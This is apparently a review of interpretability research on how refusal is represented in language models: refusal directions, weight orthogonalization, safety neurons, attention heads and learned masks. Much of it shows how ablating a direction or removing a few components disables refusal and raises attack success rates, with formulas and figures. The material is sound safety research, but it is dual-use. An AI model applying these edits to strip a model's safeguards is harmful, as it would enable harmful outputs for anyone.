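Directional ablation subtracts from an activation x its component along the unit refusal direction r̂, giving x′ = x − r̂r̂ᵀx. For example, if x = (5, 0) and r̂ = (0.6, 0.8), then r̂ᵀx = 0.6 × 5 + 0.8 × 0 = 3. Subtracting 3 × (0.6, 0.8) = (1.8, 2.4) from x leaves x′ = (3.2, −2.4), which has no component along r̂ because 0.6 × 3.2 − 0.8 × 2.4 = 0. The second coordinate changes from 0 to −2.4 because r̂ is not aligned with either axis. The researchers apply the formula after every attention and MLP block and at every token position, so that no later layer can write the direction back into the residual stream.

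Adding the direction means setting x′ = x + r at every token position, but only at the layer r came from. In the example, this moves the average harmless activation from (1, 1) to (7, 9), the average for harmful prompts.

Subtracting r also stops a model from refusing, but it damages the model more than ablation does. In the example, the average activation has a component along r̂ of 11.4 for harmful prompts and 1.4 for harmless ones. Ablation sets both to zero, which is a small change for the harmless prompts. Subtracting r changes them to 1.4 and −8.6, which puts the activations for harmless prompts well outside the range the model normally produces. On Llama-3 8B, the loss on a sample of the model's own ordinary replies rose from 0.195 to 0.213 with ablation and to 0.441 with subtraction.

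### Why this is an edit to the weights

Suppose a matrix W takes an input t and adds its output to the stream:

x_after = x_before + Wt

Ablating the result gives

x′_after = (x_before − r̂r̂ᵀx_before) + (W − r̂r̂ᵀW)t

If every earlier block has already had the direction removed from its output, x_before has no extent along r̂ and the first bracket is just x_before. So ablating the stream after this block has the same effect as replacing W by

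W′ = W − r̂r̂ᵀW

Making this replacement in every matrix that writes to the residual stream (the embeddings and the output matrices of the attention and MLP blocks), and treating the constant terms the same way, gives exactly the same output as ablating r̂ from the activations throughout the model. The argument for this starts at the embedding matrix, which turns tokens into vectors, and repeats for each block in turn. Arditi and colleagues call the edit weight orthogonalization because it makes every column of W′ orthogonal to r̂.

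If W has rows (2, 1) and (1, 3) and r̂ is the same, then r̂ᵀW is the row (2, 3). The matrix to subtract has rows (1.2, 1.8) and (1.6, 2.4), both multiples of (2, 3), so it has rank one. Subtracting it leaves the rows (0.8, −0.8) and (−0.6, 0.6), which differ from W in every entry.

In a real model, removing the refusal direction r̂ makes a rank-one change to each matrix that writes to the residual stream. The changes all share the column r̂, so in a model of width 4,096, the 4,096 numbers in r̂ specify the whole edit. But the edit alters nearly every entry of these matrices, which typically hold about a third of a model's weights. Most entries change only slightly. If a matrix had no special relation to r̂, a typical entry would change by about one part in 64, the square root of 4,096.

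The "one direction" finding therefore doesn't imply the "3 percent of the weights" finding, or vice versa. Pruning makes a usually high-rank change that alters a few scattered weights a lot, whereas orthogonalization makes a rank-one change that alters a great many weights very slightly.

Orthogonalization is much closer to the low-rank edit of Wei and colleagues, which also removes directions from the outputs of matrices but uses different directions for each matrix. Deleting only the top safety direction of each matrix broke their model, because refusing also requires general language ability. The difference in means largely avoids this problem because it subtracts whatever the model also computes on harmless prompts, which is probably why a single direction was enough here.

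### What happened to the models

Arditi and colleagues tested the ablated models on JailbreakBench, a public set of 100 harmful requests. They gave each model a refusal score, based on phrase matching, and a safety score, the share of replies that the classifier Llama Guard 2 judged safe. The intact models refused nearly every request, and ablation reduced both scores. For Llama-3 8B, ablation lowered the refusal score from 0.95 to 0.01 and the safety score from 0.97 to 0.15.

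The two scores differ because a model can fail to refuse and still produce nothing harmful. When the researchers asked an edited Llama-3 70B for irrefutable evidence that the Earth is flat, it responded that the Earth is round. A model can also produce harmful material after opening with a refusal phrase, as an edited Qwen 72B did.

The edited Llama-3 8B still repeated a refusal sentence word for word when asked to, so the edit does not simply block the usual refusal phrases.

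Adding r to the activations for 100 harmless requests made the models refuse many that they would normally answer. Gemma 7B declined to list the benefits of yoga, saying yoga "can be dangerous and potentially harmful", and declined to list some English verbs, saying this would be illegal and unethical.

The edit had little effect on general ability in most of the models. These are the changes in accuracy, in percentage points, on tests of general knowledge (MMLU), school mathematics (GSM8K) and resistance to common falsehoods (TruthfulQA):

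| Model | MMLU | GSM8K | TruthfulQA |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen 7B | −2.0 | −6.3 | −3.7 |
| Yi 34B | −1.4 | +0.5 | −3.5 |
| Gemma 7B | +0.1 | −0.7 | −2.4 |
| Llama-2 7B | −0.7 | −0.4 | −3.7 |
| Llama-2 13B | 0.0 | −0.3 | −1.4 |
| Llama-3 70B | −0.1 | −0.4 | −2.3 |

Only Qwen 7B and Yi 34B lost more than chance would explain on any test other than TruthfulQA. Llama-2 13B's drop of 0.3 points in mathematics, for instance, is well within chance variation. TruthfulQA scores fell in all 13 models, by between 1.0 and 5.9 points. Arditi and colleagues suggest that this is because the test asks about conspiracies, stereotypes and misinformation, where a model's caution affects its answers. When asked why the government lies about alien ships, the original Llama-3 8B disputed the premise, while the edited one speculated about motives.

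There is some evidence that the direction also matters in unedited models. Arditi and colleagues appended an adversarial suffix to 128 harmful instructions given to Qwen 1.8B. Activity along r̂ fell to about the level for harmless prompts, while random suffixes of the same length left it high. They tested only one adversarial suffix on one small model, but the result suggests that at least one prompt-based attack works by suppressing activity along this direction.

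### Refusals that survive the edit

The claim that refusal depends on a single direction runs into trouble in the same paper. The researchers tested six of the edited models on 159 harmful requests from another benchmark, HarmBench, with and without each model's default system prompt, a standing instruction that precedes the conversation. A classifier judged whether each reply was harmful:

| Edited model | ASR, default system prompt | ASR, no system prompt |
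|---|---|---|
| Llama-2 7B | 22.6% | 79.9% |
| Llama-2 13B | 6.9% | 61.0% |
| Llama-2 70B | 4.4% | 62.9% |
| Qwen 7B | 79.2% | 74.8% |
| Qwen 14B | 84.3% | 74.8% |
| Qwen 72B | 78.0% | 79.2% |

Llama 2's default prompt includes an instruction to avoid harmful content. With that prompt, the 70B model gave harmful replies to fewer than 5% of requests, even though none of its matrices could write r̂ to the residual stream. It presumably refused through some other mechanism. The direction is therefore necessary for refusal in Llama 2 only under some conditions.

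The wording of the prompt explains only part of the difference. The edited Qwen 7B and 14B models still had ASRs of 75.5 and 78.0 percent with the Llama 2 prompt. Across 12 system prompts, the edited Llama-2 7B had an average ASR of 30 percent (standard deviation 23 points), compared with 77 percent (standard deviation 6 points) for Qwen 7B. Llama 2 seems to respond more strongly than Qwen to instructions of this kind.

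### Cones of directions

Instead of taking a difference in means, Wollschläger, Elstner and colleagues (2025), in *The Geometry of Refusal in Large Language Models*, searched for directions by gradient descent. They started from a random vector and adjusted it to reduce the sum of three losses. The first is low when deleting the direction makes the model answer harmful requests. The second is low when adding the direction makes the model refuse harmless requests. The third penalizes any change that deleting the direction causes in the model's output on harmless requests.

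On models from the Gemma 2, Qwen2.5 and Llama 3 families, the optimized directions removed refusal about as well as the difference in means under ablation, and on average better under subtraction. Ablating them also did less damage to TruthfulQA scores. Ablating the difference in means lowered Gemma 2 9B's score by 8.3 points, while ablating the optimized direction lowered it by 4.4. For Llama 3 8B the losses were 4.1 and 1.8 points, and over seven models the optimized directions reduced the loss by 40 percent on average. So part of the damage from ablation comes from how researchers estimated the direction, and other directions can remove refusal about as well as r̂ with less damage.

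Wollschläger and colleagues then searched for whole regions of such directions. They looked for perpendicular unit vectors b₁ to b_N such that every combination

λ₁b₁ + … + λ_N b_N, with no λ negative and at least one positive

controls refusal in both ways. The set of these combinations is a cone. In two dimensions, with b₁ and b₂ along the axes, it is the quarter of the plane where neither coordinate is negative. The λ's cannot be negative because the opposite of a direction that increases refusal would reduce it. The search found cones of more than one dimension, each containing infinitely many refusal directions.

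A model can have a cone of refusal directions but only one refusal mechanism. For example, a model might refuse whenever its activity along b₁ plus its activity along b₂ exceeds 4. A harmful prompt produces 3 along each direction, and a harmless prompt produces 0 along both. Deleting either direction reduces the harmful prompt's total from 6 to 3 and stops the refusal, while adding 5 units along either direction on a harmless prompt causes a refusal. Every direction between b₁ and b₂ also works, so the model has a two-dimensional cone even though its refusal depends on only one sum.

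Wollschläger and colleagues note that perpendicular directions can still depend on each other, because later layers may compute one from the other. They therefore define a stricter test, representational independence, which requires that intervening on one direction does not change how the model uses the other across layers. They report several refusal directions that pass, and conclude that several distinct mechanisms drive refusal. The result is good evidence for separate signals, but it is less clear whether those signals lead to separate decisions, since b₁ and b₂ in the imaginary model could arise independently and still be added into the same sum.

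### Eleven kinds of refusal

Models also decline requests for reasons unrelated to harm. *There Is More to Refusal in Large Language Models* (Joad, Hawasly and colleagues, 2026) computes a difference in means for each of 11 categories of refusal. Seven concern safety or content, including hate speech, crime, unqualified professional advice and harmless prompts that look dangerous. The other four cover incomplete requests, unanswerable requests, tasks a text model cannot do, and questions that treat the model as a person.

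They compared the directions by cosine similarity, which is 1 for vectors pointing the same way and 0 for perpendicular ones. On Gemma 2 9B, repeated estimates for one category had average cosines above 0.95. Directions for different categories typically had cosines of 0.4 to 0.6. The cosine was 0.92 between hate speech and crime, but the directions for incomplete requests and the harmless prompts that look dangerous were almost perpendicular, at −0.06.

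The researchers computed ten of the 11 directions by subtracting the mean of the same pool of harmless prompts, so a cosine of 0.5 between two of them doesn't necessarily show that the two kinds of refusal share a component. Even if two categories had no special relation, their means and the shared baseline might all be equally far apart. The three points would then form an equilateral triangle, and the two directions would meet at 60 degrees, which gives a cosine of 0.5. The values of 0.8 to 0.9 among several safety categories are harder to explain this way.

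The directions all had much the same effect when Joad and colleagues added them to the model. On a balanced set of 200 prompts, every direction made Gemma refuse at least 92 percent of both the harmful and the harmless ones. Agreement at that level proves little, because any directions that make a model refuse nearly everything will look alike. Weaker settings are more informative. At medium strength, the direction for incomplete requests made Gemma refuse 47 percent of the harmless prompts, while the crime direction made it refuse all of them. At half that strength, the crime direction made Gemma refuse 98 percent of harmful prompts and 66 percent of harmless ones. The direction for treating the model as a person produced almost the same rates at medium strength, 100 and 66 percent. This fits the idea that the directions act on the same mechanism with different strengths.

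The choice of direction did affect how the model refused. On Gemma, the direction for treating the model as a person produced refusals on the grounds that it is an AI without a body, even in reply to a question about stealing. The direction for incomplete requests mostly produced statements of confusion. The pattern was weaker on Llama 3 8B, where safety was usually the most common explanation.

Deleting the directions gave very different results. On Gemma, most of the 11 directions removed under 5 percent of the refusals in a pool of prompts from all the categories, and the best removed 14 percent. Joad and colleagues see this as a sign that refusal has several components. There is a simpler explanation, though, that needs only one. Suppose the model decides by reading its activity along a direction u, and a researcher's estimate has cosine c with u. For an activation along u, deleting the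 estimate leaves a fraction 1 − c² of the activity, whereas adding the estimate works as well as adding u if the researcher scales it up by 1/c:

| Cosine with u | Activity left after deletion | Scaling needed when adding |
|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 19% | 1.1 times |
| 0.7 | 51% | 1.4 times |
| 0.5 | 75% | 2 times |
| 0.2 | 96% | 5 times |

Rough estimates of one direction would therefore all work when added and mostly fail when deleted.

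The detailed results partly support this explanation. Joad and colleagues built two directions from the same source of safety prompts, WildGuardMix. On Gemma, deleting the ordinary category direction removed 1.8 percent of refusals, but deleting the one built from a curated sample of 32 refused and 32 answered prompts removed 76 percent. The figures were 14 and 61 percent on Llama 3 8B, and 13 and 87 percent on Qwen 7B. Differences this large between two samples of the same material are probably due more to how well each estimate captures refusal than to separate mechanisms.

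Joad and colleagues also report that a direction mixed from all 11 categories removed 70 to 87 percent of refusals, and they take this as evidence of a shared core. In their detailed tables, however, those figures are for directions built in other ways, including from the curated sample for Qwen. The evenly mixed directions, with three prompts from each category, removed only 35 to 46 percent of refusals on average.

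The better evidence for a separate component comes from what the curated direction failed to remove:

| Model | Refusals removed, seven safety and content categories | Refusals removed, four other categories |
|---|---|---|
| Gemma 2 9B | 96% | 25% |
| Llama 3 8B | 65% | 53% |
| Qwen 7B | 92% | 76% |

On Gemma, a direction that eliminates almost all safety refusals leaves three quarters of other refusals in place. Some of these may not be real refusals. A model asked to translate a missing text has to request it, regardless of any change to its safety training, and Joad and colleagues note that their automatic judge counts some requests for clarification as refusals where human readers disagree. The gap on Gemma is still large enough to suggest that safety refusals and other refusals depend on partly different signals. The gaps on the other two models are much smaller.

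### Recognizing harm and deciding to refuse

The model refused nearly all the harmful prompts used to compute r and answered nearly all the harmless ones, so the difference in means cannot separate the harmfulness of a request from the model's intention to refuse it. Arditi and colleagues acknowledge that their direction might represent harm or danger. Separating the two requires prompts where only one is present, such as harmless requests that the model refuses.

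Joad and colleagues compared the usual refusal direction in Gemma, computed from harmful refused prompts minus harmless answered ones, with two contrasts that hold harmfulness constant. Harmless refused prompts minus harmless answered ones gave a direction with an average cosine of only 0.10 with the usual one. Harmful refused prompts minus harmful answered ones gave 0.47. If the usual direction represented only refusal, all three should roughly agree. It therefore appears to depend heavily on harmfulness, although the harmless contrast is the least stable of the three because models refuse few harmless prompts.

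*LLMs Encode Harmfulness and Refusal Separately* (2025) distinguishes harmfulness from refusal by token position. At the last token of the request, activations group by whether the request is harmful, while at the template tokens that follow, they group by whether the model refuses. Removing these template tokens reduced refusal of harmful requests from 100 to 85 percent on Llama-2 7B, from 98 to 81 percent on Qwen2 7B and from 96 to 59 percent on Llama-3 8B. Removing them also gives the model an unfamiliar input, so the reduction alone does not show that the decision to refuse forms at those tokens.

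The same study tested both directions by steering. Adding the harmfulness direction also led to refusals, as expected if a model refuses because it has recognized harm. But steering along the two directions produced opposite behaviour in the study's reply inversion task, which was designed to separate them. This is stronger evidence than the clustering that the directions represent different signals, because two estimates of the same signal should not have opposite effects.

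A model can therefore represent a request as harmful without refusing it. *Minionese* (Ifebi, Kong and Mehrotra, 2026) found signs of this in languages such as Hindi and Turkish. Simple classifiers could still detect harmful requests from the models' activations in settings where the models often complied.

The distinction also helps explain the refusals that r induces. Gemma declined to discuss yoga and called it dangerous. Adding r may make a model treat a harmless request as harmful, which then triggers its ordinary refusal behaviour.

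### Control without the whole mechanism

A direction can control refusal without being the whole mechanism if it is part of a process that most refusals share. In the models tested, this seems to be true of r̂ for plain harmful requests. Deleting it stops most refusals with little loss of general ability. The process begins with recognizing harm and ends with producing a refusal, and r̂ probably mixes signals from both stages. Other inputs can also trigger the refusal stage, including a system prompt in Llama 2 and an unanswerable question in Gemma.

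The edit that removes refusal also differs from the change that safety training made. Arditi and colleagues took refusal directions from four chat models and looked for them in the corresponding base models, the versions before any fine-tuning. Activity along each direction was already high on harmful prompts and low on harmless ones, much as in the chat models, although base models do not refuse by default. Safety training seems to have connected an existing signal to a new response. Deleting r̂ removes the signal that the response depends on but leaves most of what training added to the weights in place. A rank-one edit can therefore undo the effect of safety training even if training made a high-rank change across the whole network.

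## Safety neurons, attention heads and circuits

Pruning and orthogonalization remove part of an aligned model to test whether it still refuses. Researchers can also copy part of an aligned model's activity into a model without safety training to test whether that model becomes safer. In *Finding Safety Neurons in Large Language Models*, Chen, Wang and colleagues (2024) did this with the neurons (hidden units) of the MLP blocks and report that copying the activity of about 5 percent of them restores about 90 percent of safety performance.

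### Copying safety into another model

The method needs two versions of a model whose neurons correspond one to one. To make them, Chen and colleagues fine-tuned Llama 2 7B, Mistral 7B and Gemma 7B on ordinary conversations, then trained each one further to prefer less harmful replies. Both stages used (IA)³, which freezes the model's weights and trains only scaling factors, in this case one for each neuron. This training can strengthen or weaken a neuron's output but cannot change its input or output weights. The models therefore had to store their safety training in the neurons, much as a LoRA update has to be low-rank, but it was not known how many neurons this would take.

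To find the neurons that had changed most, the researchers ran both versions on the same text, a prompt followed by the reply that the conversational version had written. Each neuron's change score is

√(average over reply tokens of (activation in one version − activation in the other)²)

If a neuron's activations differ by 0, 0.4, −0.3 and 0 on four tokens, the mean squared difference is 0.0625 and the score is its square root, 0.25. In Llama 2, only 876 of more than 340,000 neurons scored above 0.1.

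A high score shows that safety training changed a neuron's activity, but not that the change affects the reply. To test this, Chen and colleagues introduced dynamic activation patching. The safety-trained model processes the text so far, and the researchers record the activity of the selected neurons. The other model then processes the same text with those neurons set to the recorded values, while it computes everything else as usual. It generates the next token, and the procedure repeats with the longer text until the reply is complete.

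They measured safety with a cost model, a separate network that scores each reply, with lower scores for safer replies. These are the average scores on harmful questions from the public BeaverTails collection after patching 20,000 neurons. The last column is the reduction in cost as a share of the original gap to the safety-trained version:

| Model receiving the activity | Before | After | Safety-trained version | Gap closed |
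|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 2 7B, conversational | −2.4 | −12.0 | −11.8 | 102% |
| Mistral 7B, conversational | −7.6 | −13.3 | −13.5 | 97% |
| Gemma 7B, conversational | −8.2 | −12.6 | −13.6 | 81% |
| Llama 2 7B, pretrained only | 2.2 | −7.2 | −11.8 | 67% |

The headline figure of 90 percent slightly overstates the effect of patching on Gemma. Gemma's patched score is 93 percent of the safety-trained version's score, but its score before patching was already 60 percent of it. On two other sets of harmful and jailbreak prompts, patching the conversational models closed 71 to 82 percent of the gap.

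The controls are good. Copying the same number of random neurons from each layer had no effect on safety, and copying lower-ranked neurons had much less effect than copying the top 20,000. The patched conversational models also predicted ordinary text about as well as before. When the researchers repeated the training with five random seeds, more than 95 percent of the located neurons were the same.

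This patching experiment tests whether the neurons are sufficient, in the weaker sense that the rest of the network can respond to the copied activity. Unlike the pruning experiments of Wei and colleagues, it does not test whether they are necessary. An aligned model might still refuse after losing these 20,000 neurons, because other neurons might compensate.

They also do not show where the model makes its decision. The copied values come from a complete safety-trained network, so the activity of a late neuron reflects the computation in all the earlier layers, including neurons outside the selected set. Most of the selected neurons in Llama 2 and Mistral are in the deeper layers, so they may pass on a decision made by other parts of the network. Copying only the 20,000 scaling factors would be a stricter test, because the receiving model would then have to compute the activity itself.

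### The alignment tax

Developers often find that safety training makes a model less helpful, an effect known as the alignment tax. To find its cause, Chen and colleagues repeated their procedure on models trained to be helpful, to reason and to extract information. The rankings of neurons for safety and helpfulness were strongly correlated, while the rankings for the other skills had much less in common with either. About 15,000 neurons appeared in both the safety and helpfulness sets.

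They then copied the activity of only these shared neurons from one model to the other. In Llama 2, activity from the helpful model raised the safe model's helpfulness score by 9.3 but also raised its cost score by 9.7, making it less safe. Copying in the opposite direction lowered the helpful model's cost by 12.9 and its helpfulness by 3.5. Mistral and Gemma showed the same pattern, though Mistral's helpfulness fell by only 1.1 while its cost fell by 11.9.

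Chen and colleagues conclude that safety and helpfulness use the same neurons but require different levels of activity. This is a plausible account of the alignment tax in these models, but the training method may exaggerate the conflict. Because it scales each neuron by one fixed factor, it cannot directly strengthen a neuron on harmful requests and weaken it on harmless ones. Ordinary fine-tuning can change a neuron's input weights, which might let the neuron respond differently to the two kinds of request. Chen and colleagues acknowledge that they do not know how full fine-tuning would affect their results.

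### Learning a mask

A ranking scores neurons one at a time, so it can miss parts that matter only together, such as two heads that each compensate when the other is removed. *SafeSeek* (Yu, Fu and colleagues, 2026) searches for a whole set at once. It multiplies the output of each unit, either an attention head or a neuron, by a mask, where 1 leaves the unit unchanged and 0 removes it. Gradient descent then learns which masks should be 0.

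Gradient descent makes small changes, so it cannot directly train a mask that can only be 0 or 1. Yu and colleagues therefore give every unit an adjustable number z, map it to a value between 0 and 1 with the sigmoid function, and round the result to get the mask. If z is 0.4, the sigmoid gives about 0.6 and the mask is 1. If training lowers z to −0.4, the sigmoid gives about 0.4 and the mask becomes 0.

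Rounding has a slope of zero almost everywhere, so it would block the gradient. The straight-through estimator avoids this by using the rounded mask when the model runs but calculating the gradient as if rounding had a slope of 1. Without it, the masks would take fractional values during training and the researchers would have to round them afterwards, which could change the model's behaviour. When Yu and colleagues left the estimator out of their refusal experiment, the resulting removal raised ASR to only 21 percent and lowered MMLU accuracy by 12.5 points.

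In its general form, the search minimizes

difference between the outputs of the full and masked models + λ × sum of the masks

The faithfulness loss measures how far the masked model's next-token probabilities depart from the full model's, using the Kullback–Leibler divergence. The sparsity loss is the sum of the masks, which favours keeping fewer units, and λ sets the balance between the two losses.

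For refusal, Yu and colleagues learn two masks together. One defines a small circuit that should refuse harmful requests by itself, and the other defines a large remainder that should keep the model's other abilities but no longer refuse. With a for a unit's mask in the remainder and b for its mask in the circuit, the sparsity loss adds up

α × a × b + β × (1 − a) + γ × b

over all units. The α term penalizes a unit for belonging to both parts, the β term penalizes leaving it out of the remainder, and the γ term penalizes including it in the circuit. A unit that belongs only to the remainder costs nothing, so the search removes a unit only when doing so improves the other losses enough.

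### What the masks found

On Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, the search selected 3.03 percent of the heads (31 of 1,024) and 0.79 percent of the neurons. Removing them raised ASR from 0.8 to 96.9 percent on prompts like those used in the search. Yu and colleagues also tried removing only heads or only neurons, and tested the results on AgentHarm, a separate set of harmful tasks for AI agents:

| Removed | ASR, familiar prompts | ASR, AgentHarm | Change in MMLU |
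|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 0.8% | 7.9% | |
| 3.03% of heads and 0.79% of neurons | 96.9% | 81.5% | −5.5 points |
| 0.32% of neurons | 96.1% | 96.6% | −5.5 points |
| 8.89% of heads | 60.2% | 60.0% | −10.4 points |

A reply counted as a successful attack only if a safety classifier judged it harmful, so gibberish is unlikely to explain the high ASRs. General ability declined moderately, with MMLU falling from 69.7 to 64.2 percent, a loss of about an eighth of the model's margin over the 25 percent expected from guessing. On Qwen3-8B, removing the selected units raised ASR from 0.3 to 99.2 percent while MMLU fell by only 2.2 points.

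Removing heads alone worked poorly, as Wei and colleagues had also found when they chose heads by a different method. Removing neurons alone worked as well as the mixed removal on familiar prompts and better on AgentHarm, so disabling refusal did not require removing the heads in the mixed set. However, Yu and colleagues use "neuron" more broadly than usual, to mean any output of a weight matrix. Their neuron-only search includes outputs inside the attention blocks, so its 0.32 percent and the 0.79 percent are shares of different totals.

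The circuit that they report as sufficient contains 0.32 percent of the heads, about three, and 1.38 percent of the neurons. With every other head and neuron masked, ASR was zero on both sets of prompts. The removed set contained only 0.79 percent of the neurons, so at least two fifths of the circuit's neurons were not in the removed set. In Qwen3-8B, the corresponding circuit contained 0.87 percent of the heads and 9.1 percent of the neurons.

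Yu and colleagues use "sparsity" to mean the share of heads they remove or set to zero. A removal at 3.03 percent sparsity therefore takes out 3.03 percent of the heads and keeps the rest, while the sufficient circuit, at 99.68 percent sparsity, keeps 0.32 percent.

The evidence for sufficiency is also much weaker than the evidence for necessity. It consists of low ASRs, and a network that has lost nearly all its neurons could score zero because it cannot write anything harmful. Yu and colleagues recognize this problem in one of their backdoor experiments, where a zero ASR came from a model that had collapsed. Their formal definition of the safety circuit requires only that it refuse harmful requests, so a circuit that refused everything would qualify. Learning a mask is a kind of training, so it may assemble a subnetwork that refuses without showing how the intact model does so.

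### Neurons that write along the refusal direction

Neither method explains what the selected neurons do. Chen and colleagues checked which words their top neurons make more likely and found food terms, conjunctions and closing brackets, but nothing related to safety. Chu, Sun and Weng (*From Detection to Refusal*, 2026) instead choose neurons by what they add to the residual stream, which connects the neurons to the refusal direction.

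They built 51 pairs of prompts that differ only in a word or so, such as a request to build a bomb and a request to build a model. For each layer, they computed a refusal direction d as a difference in means, using the residual stream during the replies to the harmful and neutral prompts. A neuron's score is

(average activation during the refusal × output weights) · d

where the dot means multiplying matching coordinates and adding the results. Take d = (0.6, 0.8). A neuron with output weights (1, 2) and an average activation of 0.5 writes (0.5, 1), so its score is 0.3 + 0.8 = 1.1. Another neuron has output weights (0.8, −0.6) and an average activation of 3. It writes (2.4, −1.8), which is perpendicular to d, so it scores zero despite being six times as active. The change score of Chen and colleagues ignores output weights, and would rank the second neuron highly if safety training had altered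 its activity a lot.

The score also shows how a small set of neurons and a single direction can both control refusal. Orthogonalization removes the component along that direction from every neuron's output and leaves the rest. Deleting the top-scoring neurons removes their entire output, but other neurons can still write along the direction.

Chu and colleagues derived their direction from the replies, whereas Arditi and colleagues measured theirs before the reply began. A refusal and a set of instructions differ in wording and subject as well as intent, so some high-scoring neurons may only help produce the words of a refusal. This is most likely in the last layers, which Arditi and colleagues excluded for that reason.

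Chu and colleagues use the same score to identify "refusal heads", the attention heads that write most strongly along the direction. They also look for "harmful detection heads", which attend more to the differing word when it is harmful. They propose that detection heads recognize a harmful request, safety neurons strengthen the signal, and refusal heads help turn that signal into a reply.

One test of the link between detection and refusal swapped the detection heads' output between the harmful and neutral runs. In five of six models, putting the neutral output into the harmful run closed 20 to 35 percent of the gap in the refusal heads' output. The opposite swap closed 39 to 71 percent. Detection heads therefore influence refusal heads, but most of the signal on harmful prompts survives without their usual output. In Llama 3 8B, the neutral output closed less than 1 percent of the gap,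 so that model must rely mainly on other routes.

Removing the highest-scoring components also made the models much easier to attack. When harmful prompts included adversarial suffixes, removing the top 1 percent of components reduced the share of safe replies from 75 to 2 percent in Llama 3 8B and from 55 to 19 percent in Qwen3 4B. Llama 2 7B was more resistant. Its share fell from 54 to 40 percent, and was still 16 percent after the top 5 percent were removed. These drops are unlikely to be the result of broken models producing gibberish, since a classifier would probably label gibberish as safe. But Chu and colleagues give no utility scores for this test, so it does not establish that the components are specific to safety.

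Strengthening the same components, by multiplying their outputs by a fixed factor, raised the average share of safe replies under newly optimized suffix attacks from 43 to about 70 percent, while accuracy on four ordinary benchmarks fell by 1.7 points on average. In five of the six models, the edit also increased refusals of harmless prompts that look dangerous, with the largest rise in Mistral 7B, from 32 to 48 percent. Larger factors could have the opposite effect on safety. Quadrupling the output of the top 5 percent of detection and refusal heads in Llama 3 8B cut its share of safe replies under the original suffix attacks from 72 to 1 percent, probably because later layers cannot handle activity so far outside the normal range.

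The selection was fairly stable when they repeated it on random samples of 80 percent of their prompt pairs. On average, two selections shared between 72 and 91 percent of all the neurons that appeared in either. But the samples also shared most of their prompts. Li and colleagues found much less agreement between separate prompt sets, though they used a stricter measure.

### Neurons shared between languages

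Models often refuse a harmful request in English but comply when the same request is in Bengali. In *Who Transfers Safety?*, Zhang, Xie and colleagues (2026) asked whether refusals in different languages depend on the same neurons. They define a neuron as a single row or column of a matrix in an attention block, not as an MLP neuron or a whole head.

For each language, they listed the 3 percent of these units whose removal most changed the model's output on jailbreak prompts, then dropped any that were also on the equivalent list for ordinary prompts. Wei and colleagues took the same set difference with weights. The two lists overlapped by more than 90 percent, so under 0.3 percent of the units remained for each language. The set is therefore small partly because the cut-off was 3 percent. A unit counts as shared if it is also in the English set.

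On translated harmful prompts from AdvBench, removing each language's full set of safety units raised the average attack success rate (ASR) from 16 to 41 percent in Qwen3-8B and from 30 to 67 percent in Llama-3.1-8B. Removing the same number of random units barely changed it. Removing only the shared units had a smaller effect, raising ASR in languages other than English from 18 to 28 percent in Qwen and from 34 to 41 percent in Llama. Random removal again had almost no effect.

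Across two benchmarks, removing the shared units added 6 to 12 points to ASR, while removing the full sets added 26 to 37. These figures do not support Zhang and colleagues' description of the two effects as comparable. Refusal in other languages depends partly on units that also matter in English, but most of the effect appears only when the language's own units are also removed. The paper reports no utility scores after these removals, so the full sets may also include units that the model needs for the language in general.

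They also argue that languages other than English are less safe because they have fewer safety units, but their overlap figures suggest that Bengali has more than English. The ordinary and jailbreak lists overlap by 94 to 95 percent in English and about 91 percent in Bengali. If both lists contain 3 percent of the units, subtracting one from the other leaves more units for Bengali.

A training experiment gives better evidence of a connection between languages. Zhang and colleagues trained only the English safety units on translated refusals, changing about 0.5 percent of each model's parameters. Llama's average ASR on MultiJail, a multilingual benchmark, fell from 31 to 2 percent. When they left Bengali out of the training data, Bengali ASR still fell from over 65 percent to under 16 percent on both benchmarks. Training the same number of random units reduced the MultiJail average to 13 percent,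 so choosing the safety units helped, but much of the improvement did not depend on which units were trained.

### Why the percentages differ

In May 2026, researchers reported that intervening on a single neuron can be enough to bypass refusal in some models. Set beside the other reported figures, this might suggest that researchers are closing in on the true size of the safety mechanism. The table shows why the figures do not form a single series:

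| Study | Unit and share | Test | Model | Effect | Utility cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wei and colleagues | 2.41% of weights | Removal | Llama 2 7B | ASR 0% to 92% | Accuracy 58% to 51% |
| Wei and colleagues | At most 6 of 4,096 ranks per matrix | Removal | Llama 2 7B | ASR 0% to 71% | None measurable |
| Karamat and Chamon | 0.19% of weights | Removal | Llama 2 7B | ASR of 53% | Accuracy 52.2% to 51.6% |
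| Arditi and colleagues | One direction | Removal | Llama 3 8B | Refusals 95% to 1% | Loss on ordinary replies 0.195 to 0.213 |
| Chen and colleagues | 5.7% of MLP neurons | Copying activity in | Llama 2 7B | Cost −2.4 to −12.0 | Almost none in predicting text |
| Yu and colleagues | 3.03% of heads, 0.79% of neurons | Removal | Llama 3.1 8B | ASR 0.8% to 96.9% | MMLU down 5.5 points |
| Yu and colleagues | 0.32% of heads, 1.38% of neurons | Keeping only these | Llama 3.1 8B | ASR 0.8% to 0.0% | None reported |
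| Chu and colleagues | Top 1% of circuit components | Removal, with suffix attack | Llama 3 8B | Safe replies 75% to 2% | None reported |
| Zhang and colleagues | Under 0.3% of attention rows and columns | Removal | Llama 3.1 8B | ASR 34% to 41%, languages other than English | None reported |

In Llama 2 7B, an MLP neuron has 12,288 weights and an attention head has about two million. The 20,000 neurons that Chen and colleagues selected are 5.7 percent of the model's neurons but contain about 3.6 percent of its weights. Safety training changed only one scaling factor per neuron, and these 20,000 factors amount to about 0.0003 percent of the model's size.

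Some of the variation comes from the choice of cut-off. Chen and colleagues used 20,000 neurons in every model, which is 5.7 percent of the neurons in Llama 2, 4.4 percent in Mistral and 2.9 percent in Gemma. Gemma's share is smaller because it has about twice as many neurons as Llama 2, not because its safety training is more concentrated.

The tests also differ in how much of the refusal mechanism a set of components must contain to pass. Removing components can stop refusals by breaking just one necessary step, so the smallest successful removal may be far smaller than the mechanism it disables. A circuit that works alone must contain every step, from recognizing the request to writing the reply. When a study copies activity into another model, the receiving model still uses its own components to understand and write text, and the copied activity may reflect a refusal already computed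 by the donor model.

Even two removals of the same kind of unit are comparable only if they produce a similar attack success rate (ASR) and a similar loss of general ability. They must also be tested on the same kind of prompts, because the smallest deletions in Wei et al. had little effect on plain harmful prompts but a large effect when adversarial suffixes were added.

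## Overlap with general ability and the failure of freezing

Many of the weights that matter for refusals in Llama 2 7B chat also matter for ordinary answers, so Wei and colleagues excluded the shared weights before deleting any. The size of the overlap is evidence about whether any region of the network is used only for safety.

### How far refusals and ordinary answers share weights

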